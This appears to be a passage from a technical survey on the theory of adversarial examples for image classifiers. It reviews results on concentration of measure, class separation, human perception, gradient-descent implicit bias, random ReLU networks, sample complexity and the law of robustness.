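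They illustrate this on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues proved their simplest theorem. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its points' distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. In high dimensions, the area very close to P is so small that the density at P is infinite, so the impossibility bound guarantees nothing. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so a flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two. Moving the cut out to 0.2 protects the first class against all changes smaller than 0.1 and misclassifies almost none of the second class, because almost none of the sphere lies within 0.2 of P.

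The example is artificial, but it proves that high dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples unavoidable. It doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because those cover spread-out data. It also doesn't contradict the results on computational hardness, because Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists without giving a general way to find it. To apply their result to photographs, we need to know whether real classes are both separated and localised.

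### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels within each of four datasets. These were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

| Data set | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance ÷ budget |
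|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a handful of images were first excluded because they were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger still.

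A robust classifier exists if the ratio of the distance between classes to the attacker's budget is above 2. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier labels each input with the class that has the nearest member. An attacker who changes an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r would be 27 grey levels, and attackers are usually allowed eight.

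However, the proof depends on the distance between all possible images in the classes, and the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that images close to another class must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value, and each image has thousands of these values, so two unrelated photographs are almost always far apart, even if both show dogs. A gap between the dog and cat images in a data set is therefore weak evidence of a gap between all possible dog and cat images.

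Separation also doesn't make the classifier easy to learn. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known image then mislabels it. The classifier in the proof avoids this error only because it has access to every possible member of each class.

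### Measuring concentration in real images

For the theorems that start from a classifier's mistakes, we need to check whether even a small error region is close to nearly all real images. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested this by searching for counterexamples. Among regions that contain at least a given share of the images, they looked for the one with the fewest images within distance ε of it. If a classifier made its mistakes exactly in that region, those images would be the ones an attacker could push into an error. The search can miss the best region, so, apart from sampling error, the true limit may be more favourable to the defender than the estimate.

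For ℓ∞ changes, "Empirically Measuring Concentration" covered the densest clusters of images with boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. On CIFAR-10, it found a region that held 5.9% of test images, and 18.1% were in the region or could be moved into it by changing each pixel by at most eight grey levels. An adversarially trained network from 2018 misclassified 53% of test images under attack. That network also made more errors without an attack, so the paper repeated the search with a similar error rate, and the 18.1% rose to 29%. On MNIST the gap was small, with 8.3% for the region found by the search and 10.7% for the trained network. This seemed to fit the suspicion of Shafahi and colleagues that adversarially trained digit classifiers are already close to the limit.

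That agreement disappeared two years later, when Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) used a better search method in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. Their method searches for regions that lie on one side of a flat cut. On artificial bell-curve data with 784 values per example, where the right answer is 84.13%, it gave 84.18%. Every region the earlier method found there expanded to cover all the data. On CIFAR-10, with the same budget of eight grey levels, the new method found a region that grew only from 5.2% to 6.3% of the data. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, it found one that grew from 1.25% to 1.75%.

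Average brightness helps show why flat cuts expand so slowly. Changing every value in an image by eight grey levels shifts its average brightness by at most eight levels, while the averages of real photographs differ by tens of levels, so the change can bring few new photographs into the darkest 5%. In 32 by 32 images of independent random values, the average has a standard deviation of only 1.3 grey levels, so the same change can bring nearly every image into the darkest 5%. The theorems require many independent sources of variation, which photographs lack.

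Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' weakness on these image sets. This is fair if limited to the argument that a few errors force widespread vulnerability. But the robust classifier their result implies gives the correct label everywhere outside the region and errs everywhere inside it. They leave open whether any learning method could produce such a classifier.

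Zhang and Evans (2021) argue in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that no sensible method would produce the error region that expands most slowly. In a simple case with two bell-curve classes, that region lies far out on one side, among the easiest inputs, while trained classifiers make most of their mistakes near the border between the classes. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only for regions containing images that people find ambiguous.

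Zhang and Evans measured how far people disagree with an image's official label, using a version of the CIFAR-10 test set labelled by many people. An image scores 0 if everyone gives it its official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone prefers the same other label. The average score is below 0.1 over all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that the best robust networks get wrong. Zhang and Evans then required a classifier's mistakes to have an average score of at least 0.17. They estimated that a classifier that misclassifies 8% of unaltered images could reach a robust accuracy of about 82% under this requirement, compared with 90% without it. The best network at the time reached 66%.

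| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Error region or network | Errors without an attack | Errors within the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Region found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Region found by Prescott and colleagues | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Adversarially trained network, 2018 | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Region found by Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 29.2% |
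| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Region found by Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ambiguous region found by Zhang and Evans | 8% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained network, 2018 | 12.7% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best robust network in 2021 | 8% | 34% |

Even accounting for ambiguous images, about half of the 2021 network's failures under attack are above the estimated limit. But the measurements used only small images, so they don't show how concentration changes as resolution rises.

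### How much space an image class takes up

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation at several resolutions, shrinking large pictures so that the content stayed the same. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures sorted by generator (ResynthDB). For each class, they found the perpendicular directions in which its images vary, then multiplied the class's full widths in those directions to get the volume of a box that contains every image in the class. They write this volume as e^(−λn), so e^(−λ) is a typical width (the geometric mean).

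| Data set | λ, class average, 32 × 32 | λ, class average, 96 × 96 | λ, whole set, 32 × 32 | λ, whole set, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 1.17 | 2.46 |

For VegSeed, the typical width falls from 0.45 for 32 by 32 images to 0.05 for 96 by 96 images. The volume would shrink exponentially with dimension even if λ stayed constant, and here λ rises.

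A class packed into a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a peak density of at least e^(λn). Putting this into the cube theorem gives a guarantee of at most

1 − exp(−n(πγ − λ)) / (2π√(nγ)),

where γ is the MSE of the attack. In high dimensions this is positive only if γ is above roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80 the threshold is an MSE of about 0.25, or a typical change of half the full pixel range. An attacker with that budget could repaint almost any picture as plain mid-grey, which never takes an MSE of more than 0.25. Successful attacks on real networks typically have an MSE of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. At 96 by 96 the threshold rises to 0.93, so the theorem has even less to offer at higher resolution.

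The volume estimates are unreliable, especially at 96 by 96. An image of that size has 27,648 values, so measuring the width in every direction takes more than 27,648 images. VegSeed has 300 original images per class, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded to about 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing them. They describe the expanded set as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

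With barely more samples than dimensions, the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent, normally distributed data, a standard formula from random matrix theory gives a resulting error in λ of about 0.4 at 96 by 96 pixels and 0.03 at 32 by 32. That would explain less than a fifth of λ's rise from 0.80 to 2.91. But the samples are altered copies of 300 images and so are far from independent. The real error could therefore be larger, and the exact rate at which λ rises is not very reliable.

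The conclusion about the cube theorem is much safer. The theorem guarantees nothing at an MSE of 10⁻⁴ unless λ is below about 0.0003, which means a typical width of at least 0.9997. The estimate of λ is 0.80, based on about ten times as many images as dimensions, and it would have to be more than 2,500 times too high for the guarantee to apply.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated that real images might be this thinly spread, and suggested adding random noise to each pixel. This gives the data a finite peak density, so the theorem applies. But small noise doesn't help much. Noise of up to eight grey levels in either direction spreads each image over a cube with sides of 0.063. For a class much thinner than the noise, U is then about 16ⁿ, and the theorem still guarantees nothing below an MSE of 0.88.

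Bell-curve noise is more useful, because the noisy copies of any one photograph meet the assumptions of the theorems about classifiers' mistakes. If a classifier is 99% accurate on copies with noise of 25 grey levels, at least half of the copies lie within a distance of 0.23 of one it gets wrong. On a 224 by 224 image, that is about 0.15 grey levels per value. Localisation cannot prevent this result, but the result applies only to noisy photographs, and only if the classifier makes some errors on them.

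The table also shows why localisation alone is weak evidence of robustness. In ResynthDB at 96 by 96, λ is 2.70 for the average class and 2.46 for all the images together, so most of the localisation is common to all the classes. Pictures of every kind have smooth areas and correlated neighbouring pixels, which confine them to a small part of the cube. The classes could therefore still be packed into the same small region, which is the case Pal and colleagues warn about. The enlarged digits show that λ can rise without any gain in robustness, since duplicating pixels makes λ infinite but leaves the limit unchanged. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real classes are also separated in the way Pal and colleagues require.

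### Does human vision settle the question?

Nobody can measure this separation directly, so Pal and colleagues, like Bubeck and colleagues, use human perception as evidence. People sometimes confuse a badly written 5 with a 6 but seem to cope well with small pixel changes. If people are robust to such changes, then a robust labelling exists, and natural images must be localised. This argument is attractive because it needs no estimate of density or volume, but it depends on how robust people are, which several groups have tested.

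*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) briefly showed people images that had been altered to fool neural networks. In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, and the alterations still biased them towards the one the attack was aimed at, which a general loss of image quality wouldn't do.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. The changes were between 2 and 16 grey levels. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people picked the version the networks favoured about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. So people pick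 up some of the same signal as the networks, but a slight preference in a forced choice is a much weaker effect than mistaking an elephant for a clock.

Some of the agreement between people and networks may come from how researchers set up the experiments. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement on adversarial images was weak, and dropped to near chance after controlling for the choice of images and permitted answers. This is evidence against the idea that people and networks see adversarial images the same way. It is weaker evidence that people are robust, because people could have their own adversarial examples that don't fool networks.

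In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects by computing the changes on networks with adversarial training. They showed the altered 224 by 224 images for a fifth of a second to people who chose among nine animal categories. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, or about 20 grey levels per value, roughly 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. Random noise and changes computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect on people at the same size.

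If most people now see a cat, it is debatable whether the picture is an adversarial example, since human judgement defines the right answer. But in that case, most photographs lie within 20 grey levels per value of the border between what people call a dog and what they call a cat. Gaziv and colleagues used images from Restricted ImageNet, one of the sets in which Yang and colleagues found wide gaps between classes, and they note that their budget is well below the typical distance between two natural images. The gaps between photographs in a collection therefore overstate how far a photograph is from the nearest picture that people would put in another class.

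These changes are still 8 to 80 times as large per value as the ones that typically fool networks. The comparison somewhat favours people, because every attack on them is a transfer attack. Ford and co-workers, as recounted by Veerabadran and colleagues, also argue that people, like machines, must have adversarial examples because they make mistakes on noisy images. But none of these experiments made people misname what they saw when each value changed by at most one or two grey levels, so human vision remains the best available evidence that a labelling robust to changes of that size exists.

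## Theorems about the networks that training produces

Human vision suggests that images can be labelled in a way that withstands small changes, so the fault may lie with the classifiers people train rather than with the images. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) argue this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They point out that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so higher resolution should, if anything, make images easier to classify. Their explanation for why networks get worse instead starts with a single neuron.

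### One neuron with many inputs

An artificial neuron connected to all d values of an image multiplies each value by a number called a weight and adds up the results. Before training, programmers set the weights at random, with a typical size of 1/√d, so that the sum has about the same size for any d. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the sum's typical size is at most about 1.

An attacker who may change every value by ε can raise the values with positive weights and lower the rest. Each change then moves the output by about ε/√d in the same direction, and all d of them together move it by

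d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d.

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the output moves by only about ε, which is 1/255 for a change of one grey level per value.

| Image | Values (d) | Chosen signs | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 1,920 × 1,080 | 6,220,800 | 9.8 | 0.004 |

On the 224 by 224 photograph, a change that nobody can see moves the output by more than its typical size.

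*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already attributed the vulnerability to this adding-up, but its argument treated the size of the weights as fixed, so the effect grew in proportion to d. A full-HD screenshot would then be 2,025 times as vulnerable as a 32 by 32 picture. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the growth rate to √d, which makes the screenshot 45 times as vulnerable.

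They then extended the argument to networks with many layers, using the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input value. Their theorem covers feedforward networks of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Before training, the ℓ2 length of the gradient doesn't depend on d. The effect of a change of a given ℓ2 size is therefore the same at every resolution, while the effect of a change of a given MSE grows as √d. The layout of the network hardly affects this result. A neuron in a convolutional network takes input from only a small window of the picture, but the contributions of all the windows add up to give the same scaling with d.

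To test whether the law holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained similar convolutional networks at each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients still grew as √d, and so did the networks' vulnerability to attacks of at most a fifth of a grey level per value. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, eliminated it. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness was then the same at all four sizes, which agrees with what Shafahi and colleagues found on enlarged digits. Training even harder for robustness quickly reduced accuracy, although many adversarial perturbations were still invisible.

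For photographs with a native width of 256 pixels, adversarial training worked better on the full-size images than on shrunken copies, so extra pixels can help if the training method uses them well.

As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the gap between the two grew in proportion to √d. The cause may be that a network reverts towards its random starting state on images outside its training set.

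### Random networks

Three papers prove that networks in that starting state have adversarial examples. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studies networks with random weights in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, in almost all such networks, some change of ℓ2 size about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. An attacker can find this change by following the gradient in small steps.

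Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that a single step is enough to find an adversarial example in much wider two-layer networks. Suppose each input value has a size of about 1, so the input has length √d. The output and the length of its gradient are then both about 1. If the network were exactly linear, a step of length 1 against the gradient would bring the output to about zero, and a slightly longer step would flip its sign. The network isn't linear, but its gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to √d, so such a short step has nearly the same effect as it would in a linear network.

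Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended this to any fixed number of layers.

| Result | Layers | Width condition | Search that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, 2021 | Two | For ReLU, at least about d·log²d neurons but fewer than about exp(d^0.24) | One gradient step |
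| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |

For a 224 by 224 image, ‖x‖/√d is 0.26% of ‖x‖. The theorems multiply this by constants, and Bartlett and colleagues' constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. They also prove that their result needs some limit on depth. When the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network can give nearly the same output for every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

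These theorems assume nothing about how the data are distributed, so they apply even where a robust classifier exists. But they describe random networks, which haven't learned to classify anything. Daniely and Schacham also tested trained networks of two to eight layers on the simple task of telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. For most of 1,000 digits, scaled to a length of 28, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear in general.

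### What gradient descent prefers

Gradient descent trains a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Theorists often study gradient flow, an idealised version with infinitely small steps. A large network can fit the same training examples in many ways, and gradient descent tends to reach some of these solutions rather than others. This tendency is called its implicit bias.

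Earlier work had found that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks, with the usual measures of error, is biased towards small weights. Once every training example is on the correct side, it heads towards the smallest weights that still give each example an output of at least 1 in the correct direction. (Strictly, it reaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the minimum itself.) This bias helps the robustness of a linear classifier because it puts the boundary as far as possible from the examples, but Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that it can harm robustness when the network has a hidden layer.

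Their illustration has d training points, each on its own axis at distance √d from the origin. Half are labeled +1 and half are labeled −1. Two networks, each with one neuron per point, give the correct output at every point.

- In the first network, each neuron has a threshold, so it responds only to inputs near its own point. No change smaller than √d/2 flips an answer.
- The second network has weights half as large and no thresholds. At any training point, all the other neurons are exactly on the edge of switching on. A small push towards all the −1 points at once switches on d/2 neurons, each contributing −4/d. Together they contribute −2, which takes the output from +1 to −1. The push has a length of about 2.8, however large d is.

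At d = 10,000, the first network withstands any input change of size up to 50, while a change of size 2.8 can cause an error in the second. But training is biased toward the second because its weights are smaller.

The theorem covers nearly perpendicular training points and applies to two-layer networks of any width, whatever their starting weights. Whichever network gradient flow converges to, an attacker can flip its classification of every training example by adding one fixed change to the examples in one class and subtracting it from those in the other. With about d such points, the size of this change doesn't grow with d, even though there is a network that withstands changes of order √d. The change depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that gradient flow could produce from that data, which may partly explain why transfer attacks work.

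The proof requires fewer training examples than input dimensions and covers only the training examples. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with more examples than the proof allows, using random points with random labels in up to d = 1,000 dimensions. With as many as d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 at d = 1,000), a single change much smaller than √d flipped the network's classification of at least 92% of them. Networks with 100 neurons and networks with 8,000 were about equally fragile.

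Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by assuming that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. They proved that gradient flow then leads to a network that is accurate on new data, but input changes much smaller than √d can fool it, even though another network of the same kind withstands changes of order √d.

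Their conditions are demanding, however. If the noise within each cluster is as large as the cluster centre, the constants in the proof allow only three clusters in a full-HD input, and the conditions fail even for two clusters in a 224 by 224 image. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the same thing may happen when they are not met.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) follows gradient descent throughout training on clustered data and finds that neurons learn the average of several cluster centres instead of learning to detect each cluster separately. Suppose that there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with perpendicular centres of length 1, and that the network has one neuron per class that responds to the sum of that class's centres. An attacker can take an input at one of the centres and move it slightly away from all 50 centres of its own class and towards all 50 of the other.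 A shift of just over 0.01 in each of these 100 directions flips the answer, because the effects on the output add up, and the total change has length just over 0.1. A classifier that picks the nearest centre would withstand changes of up to 0.71 to the same input.

With K clusters, the change that fools the averaging network has size about 1/√K. The number of pixels matters only indirectly, because a higher-dimensional space can contain more perpendicular clusters.

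### Directions that the data never use

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied data that vary in only some of the d input directions and are perpendicular to the other ℓ. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, which has no component in the unused directions, so the weights there keep their random starting values throughout training. These weights have no effect on real data, but an attacker can exploit them by perturbing inputs in those directions.

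With standard starting weights, the gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

where k of the m hidden neurons are active. If half of the neurons are active and 93% of the directions are unused, this is 0.48. For comparison, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 directions hold 95% of the variation between images, which leaves 93% of the directions with very little.

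A large gradient doesn't guarantee that an adversarial example exists, so Melamed and colleagues proved separately that one does. The change needed is proportional to the size of the output and to √(d/ℓ), and again the same direction works for every input. The factor √(d/ℓ) is 1.41 when half of the directions are unused and about 1 when nearly all are, so raising the unused share above half makes little difference. This proof also requires far fewer neurons than unused directions, which allows at most about 200 hidden neurons for a 224 by 224 image. They call this a limitation of their technique.

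A step in an unused direction takes the input away from the real examples of every class equally, so the right answer should not change. A classifier could easily avoid errors from such steps by first projecting each input onto the data's subspace. Low intrinsic dimension, like localised data, can therefore make robustness possible in principle while ordinary training leaves the network vulnerable. The enlarged photographs used by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are an extreme case. A copy 256 pixels wide has 196,608 values, but because its pixels are copied, they vary in at most 3,072 directions, which leaves more than 98% of the directions unused.

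Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to start training with smaller weights. If their typical size is about 1/d instead of 1/√d, an attacker who changes the image only in the unused directions needs a change comparable in length to the image itself. The second is to penalize large weights, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including those that the data do not affect. This can be slow. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0001, shrinking those unaffected weights to the level in the paper's result takes about 630,000 steps for a 224 by 224 image.

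In their experiments on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, they used smaller starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network. Unrestricted attacks then needed larger changes, but attacks confined to the data's own subspace worked about as well as before, so this remedy removes only part of the weakness. Shrinking the starting weights in every layer is riskier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that the signal in a deep network can then fade so much that training fails.

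Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* for two-layer convolutional networks with small starting weights. After training, the network's filters vary in about as many directions as the objects in the images do, even if noisy backgrounds vary in many more. The researchers didn't test attacks, but we would expect this result if little of the random starting state survives training.

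### Attacks that provably preserve the right answer

Some of the theorems about every classifier count a change to the input as a successful attack even when it changes the true label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) excludes such changes. In its simplest setting, the true label depends on which side of a flat boundary the input lies on, and the model has learned a slightly different flat boundary. The attacker may move the input only parallel to the true boundary, so the true label can't change.

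If the model's boundary is tilted relative to the true one, moving parallel to the true boundary can still cross it. Let m be the cosine of the angle between the two boundaries. For inputs drawn from a bell curve, with typical length 1, the probability that such an attack of ℓ2 size ε exists is

2Φ(ε√d · √(1 − m²)) − 1,

where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative function. With m = 0.99, the model misclassifies 4.5% of ordinary inputs at any d. An attack of 1% of the input's length exists for 6% of inputs at d = 3,072, for 42% at d = 150,528 and for 99.96% at d = 6,220,800. Only perfect alignment (m = 1) escapes this trend.

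More training data improves the alignment, and Vilucchio and colleagues find that errors from these label-preserving attacks fall faster than errors from attacks in general. But in their setting, even the best possible learning method leaves some misalignment when the number of examples per dimension is finite.

The formula assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions, but real images don't. When most of the variation lies in a few directions, attacks become less likely. However, a model is more vulnerable when its misplaced weight lies in directions with little variation than when it lies in directions with more. This is a milder version of the problem with unused directions, and it arises without a hidden layer.

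### Settings in which training finds a robust network

Changing the activation function can reverse the implicit bias on clustered data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) replaces ReLU with a polynomial version, which raises the neuron's output to a power. Neurons then tend to learn individual cluster centres instead of averages of them, and the trained network withstands changes to its input comparable in size to the distance between clusters.

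Raising each neuron's output to a power also makes it harder for small changes to add up. If an attacker raises the input of 50 ReLU neurons from 0 to 0.1 each, they contribute 5 in total, enough to overwhelm a correct output of 1. If each neuron cubes its output, they contribute only 0.05.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove a stronger result for bell-curve clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length. They work out the largest ℓ2 attack that any classifier could withstand while staying accurate, then show that gradient flow on a two-layer network with polynomial ReLU finds a classifier that reaches this limit without adversarial examples in training. They note that ordinary ReLU networks still learn averages on such data, even when they start with small weights. The type of neuron can therefore determine whether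 training on the same data produces a fragile network or an optimally robust one.

Unlike gradient flow, real training has limited time. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied how long convergence takes in about the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but for almost all starting weights the boundary's error after t steps is proportional to 1/ln(t). Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion.

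The boundary converges slowly because its position is a fraction. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as ln(t). Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, but a network can be robust before the boundary converges. Under their update rules, with a step size of 0.01 and a numerator of 0.5, the network withstands about 95% of the largest possible change after a million steps. Smaller starting weights would shrink the numerator and bring the boundary closer to its limit. The result matters more for proofs that rely on gradient flow reaching its endpoint, because those proofs don't establish how robust a network is when training stops.

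### How far this is from deployed models

Most of the proofs about trained networks concern networks with two layers and a yes-or-no output, trained on artificial data. The vision models inside AI agents have dozens of layers and use components that none of these proofs cover, such as attention, which lets one part of an image affect how the network processes another. Even the √d theorem, which allows many layers, leaves out residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that most large networks use. Developers also train these models on huge, varied image collections, usually with a penalty on large weights, so less of the random starting state may remain after training.

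Experiments fill part of this gap. Bubeck and colleagues found that one gradient step also flips the output of random networks with up to six hidden layers, if the layers and inputs are large enough. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their convolutional networks followed the √d law after ordinary training on real photographs. These results make it plausible that the same mechanisms operate in larger models, but we can't tell from them how much of a deployed model's weakness comes from averaging, from unused directions or from something else.

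The positive results have the same gap, because raw photographs don't form neat bell-curve clusters with perpendicular centres, although a large model's internal representations of them may come closer. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for approximate clusters of this kind inside pretrained models and use them to derive certificates. Such clusters can protect an agent against altered pixels only if the layers that turn pixels into representations don't greatly magnify small changes. The √d law suggests that ordinary training doesn't ensure this.

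## What robustness costs in data, model size and computing power

Adversarial training produces far more robust networks than ordinary training, yet small changes still fool them on many photographs that people label correctly. If a robust classifier for photographs exists, it is hard to find. Theorists have proved that, for some problems, robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, a much larger network, or an infeasible amount of computation. It is harder to say whether classifying photographs is one of these problems, and the best evidence comes from adversarial training at increasingly large scale.

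### Learning from one example, or from hundreds

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many training examples robustness requires for artificial data with two classes. Each class is a bell-curve cloud of points in d dimensions. The centre of one cloud is a hidden pattern of d numbers with a typical size of 1, and the centre of the other is the same pattern with every sign reversed. The noise in each value has a typical size of about d^(1/4), ignoring a constant. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about 20 times the typical size of the numbers in the pattern.

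One labelled example is still enough for 99% accuracy if the learner uses it as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input, the hidden pattern contributes about d to the weighted sum, while most of the noise cancels out.

However, these weights are mostly noise, which an attacker can exploit. Shifting every value by ε against the weights moves the sum by about ε · d · d^(1/4), which is more than d unless ε is tiny. Averaging n examples divides both the noise in the weights and the effect of the attack by √n, so the attack stops working once n exceeds about ε²√d.

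Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every method has a robust accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. This is because the learner's best estimate of the hidden pattern is then so uncertain that all its values are smaller than ε, so an attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Both classes then look identical to anyone who knows only the training examples, so the same change defeats every learning method.

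The extra data requirement is moderate. √d is 55 for a 32 by 32 picture, 388 for a 224 by 224 one and 2,494 for a full-HD screenshot. Bubeck and colleagues also proved a general upper limit on the number of examples needed. If one of a known set of candidate classifiers is robust, the number of examples needed to identify it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 2^d candidates require only about d examples. However, the method tests every candidate, which would take far too long.

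The gap can also vanish. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second kind of data, in which every value is either −1 or +1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough, even under attack. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a fixed rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10 photographs.

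On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network learned to withstand attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on images it had seen, and more data should help it extend that robustness to new ones. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

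### The law of robustness

Network size may be a separate obstacle. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the ℓ2 size of the input change that caused it. If a network outputs +1 or −1 at the training points, no change smaller than 1/L can flip the sign there. For a network with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, they prove that L must be at least about

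√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting the examples at all takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L close to 1, takes about n·d.

The argument is short if we suppose that the labels are random and the network must match all of them.

1. Take a single function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its output on random inputs stays within about L/√d of its average. It can't often be close to +1 and also often be close to −1, so one of these outputs has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
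2. About half of the examples carry the label that this function rarely outputs. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A network with p parameters of limited precision can represent only about e^p different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function with a small bump at every training point fits the data smoothly and can be described with n(d + 1) numbers.

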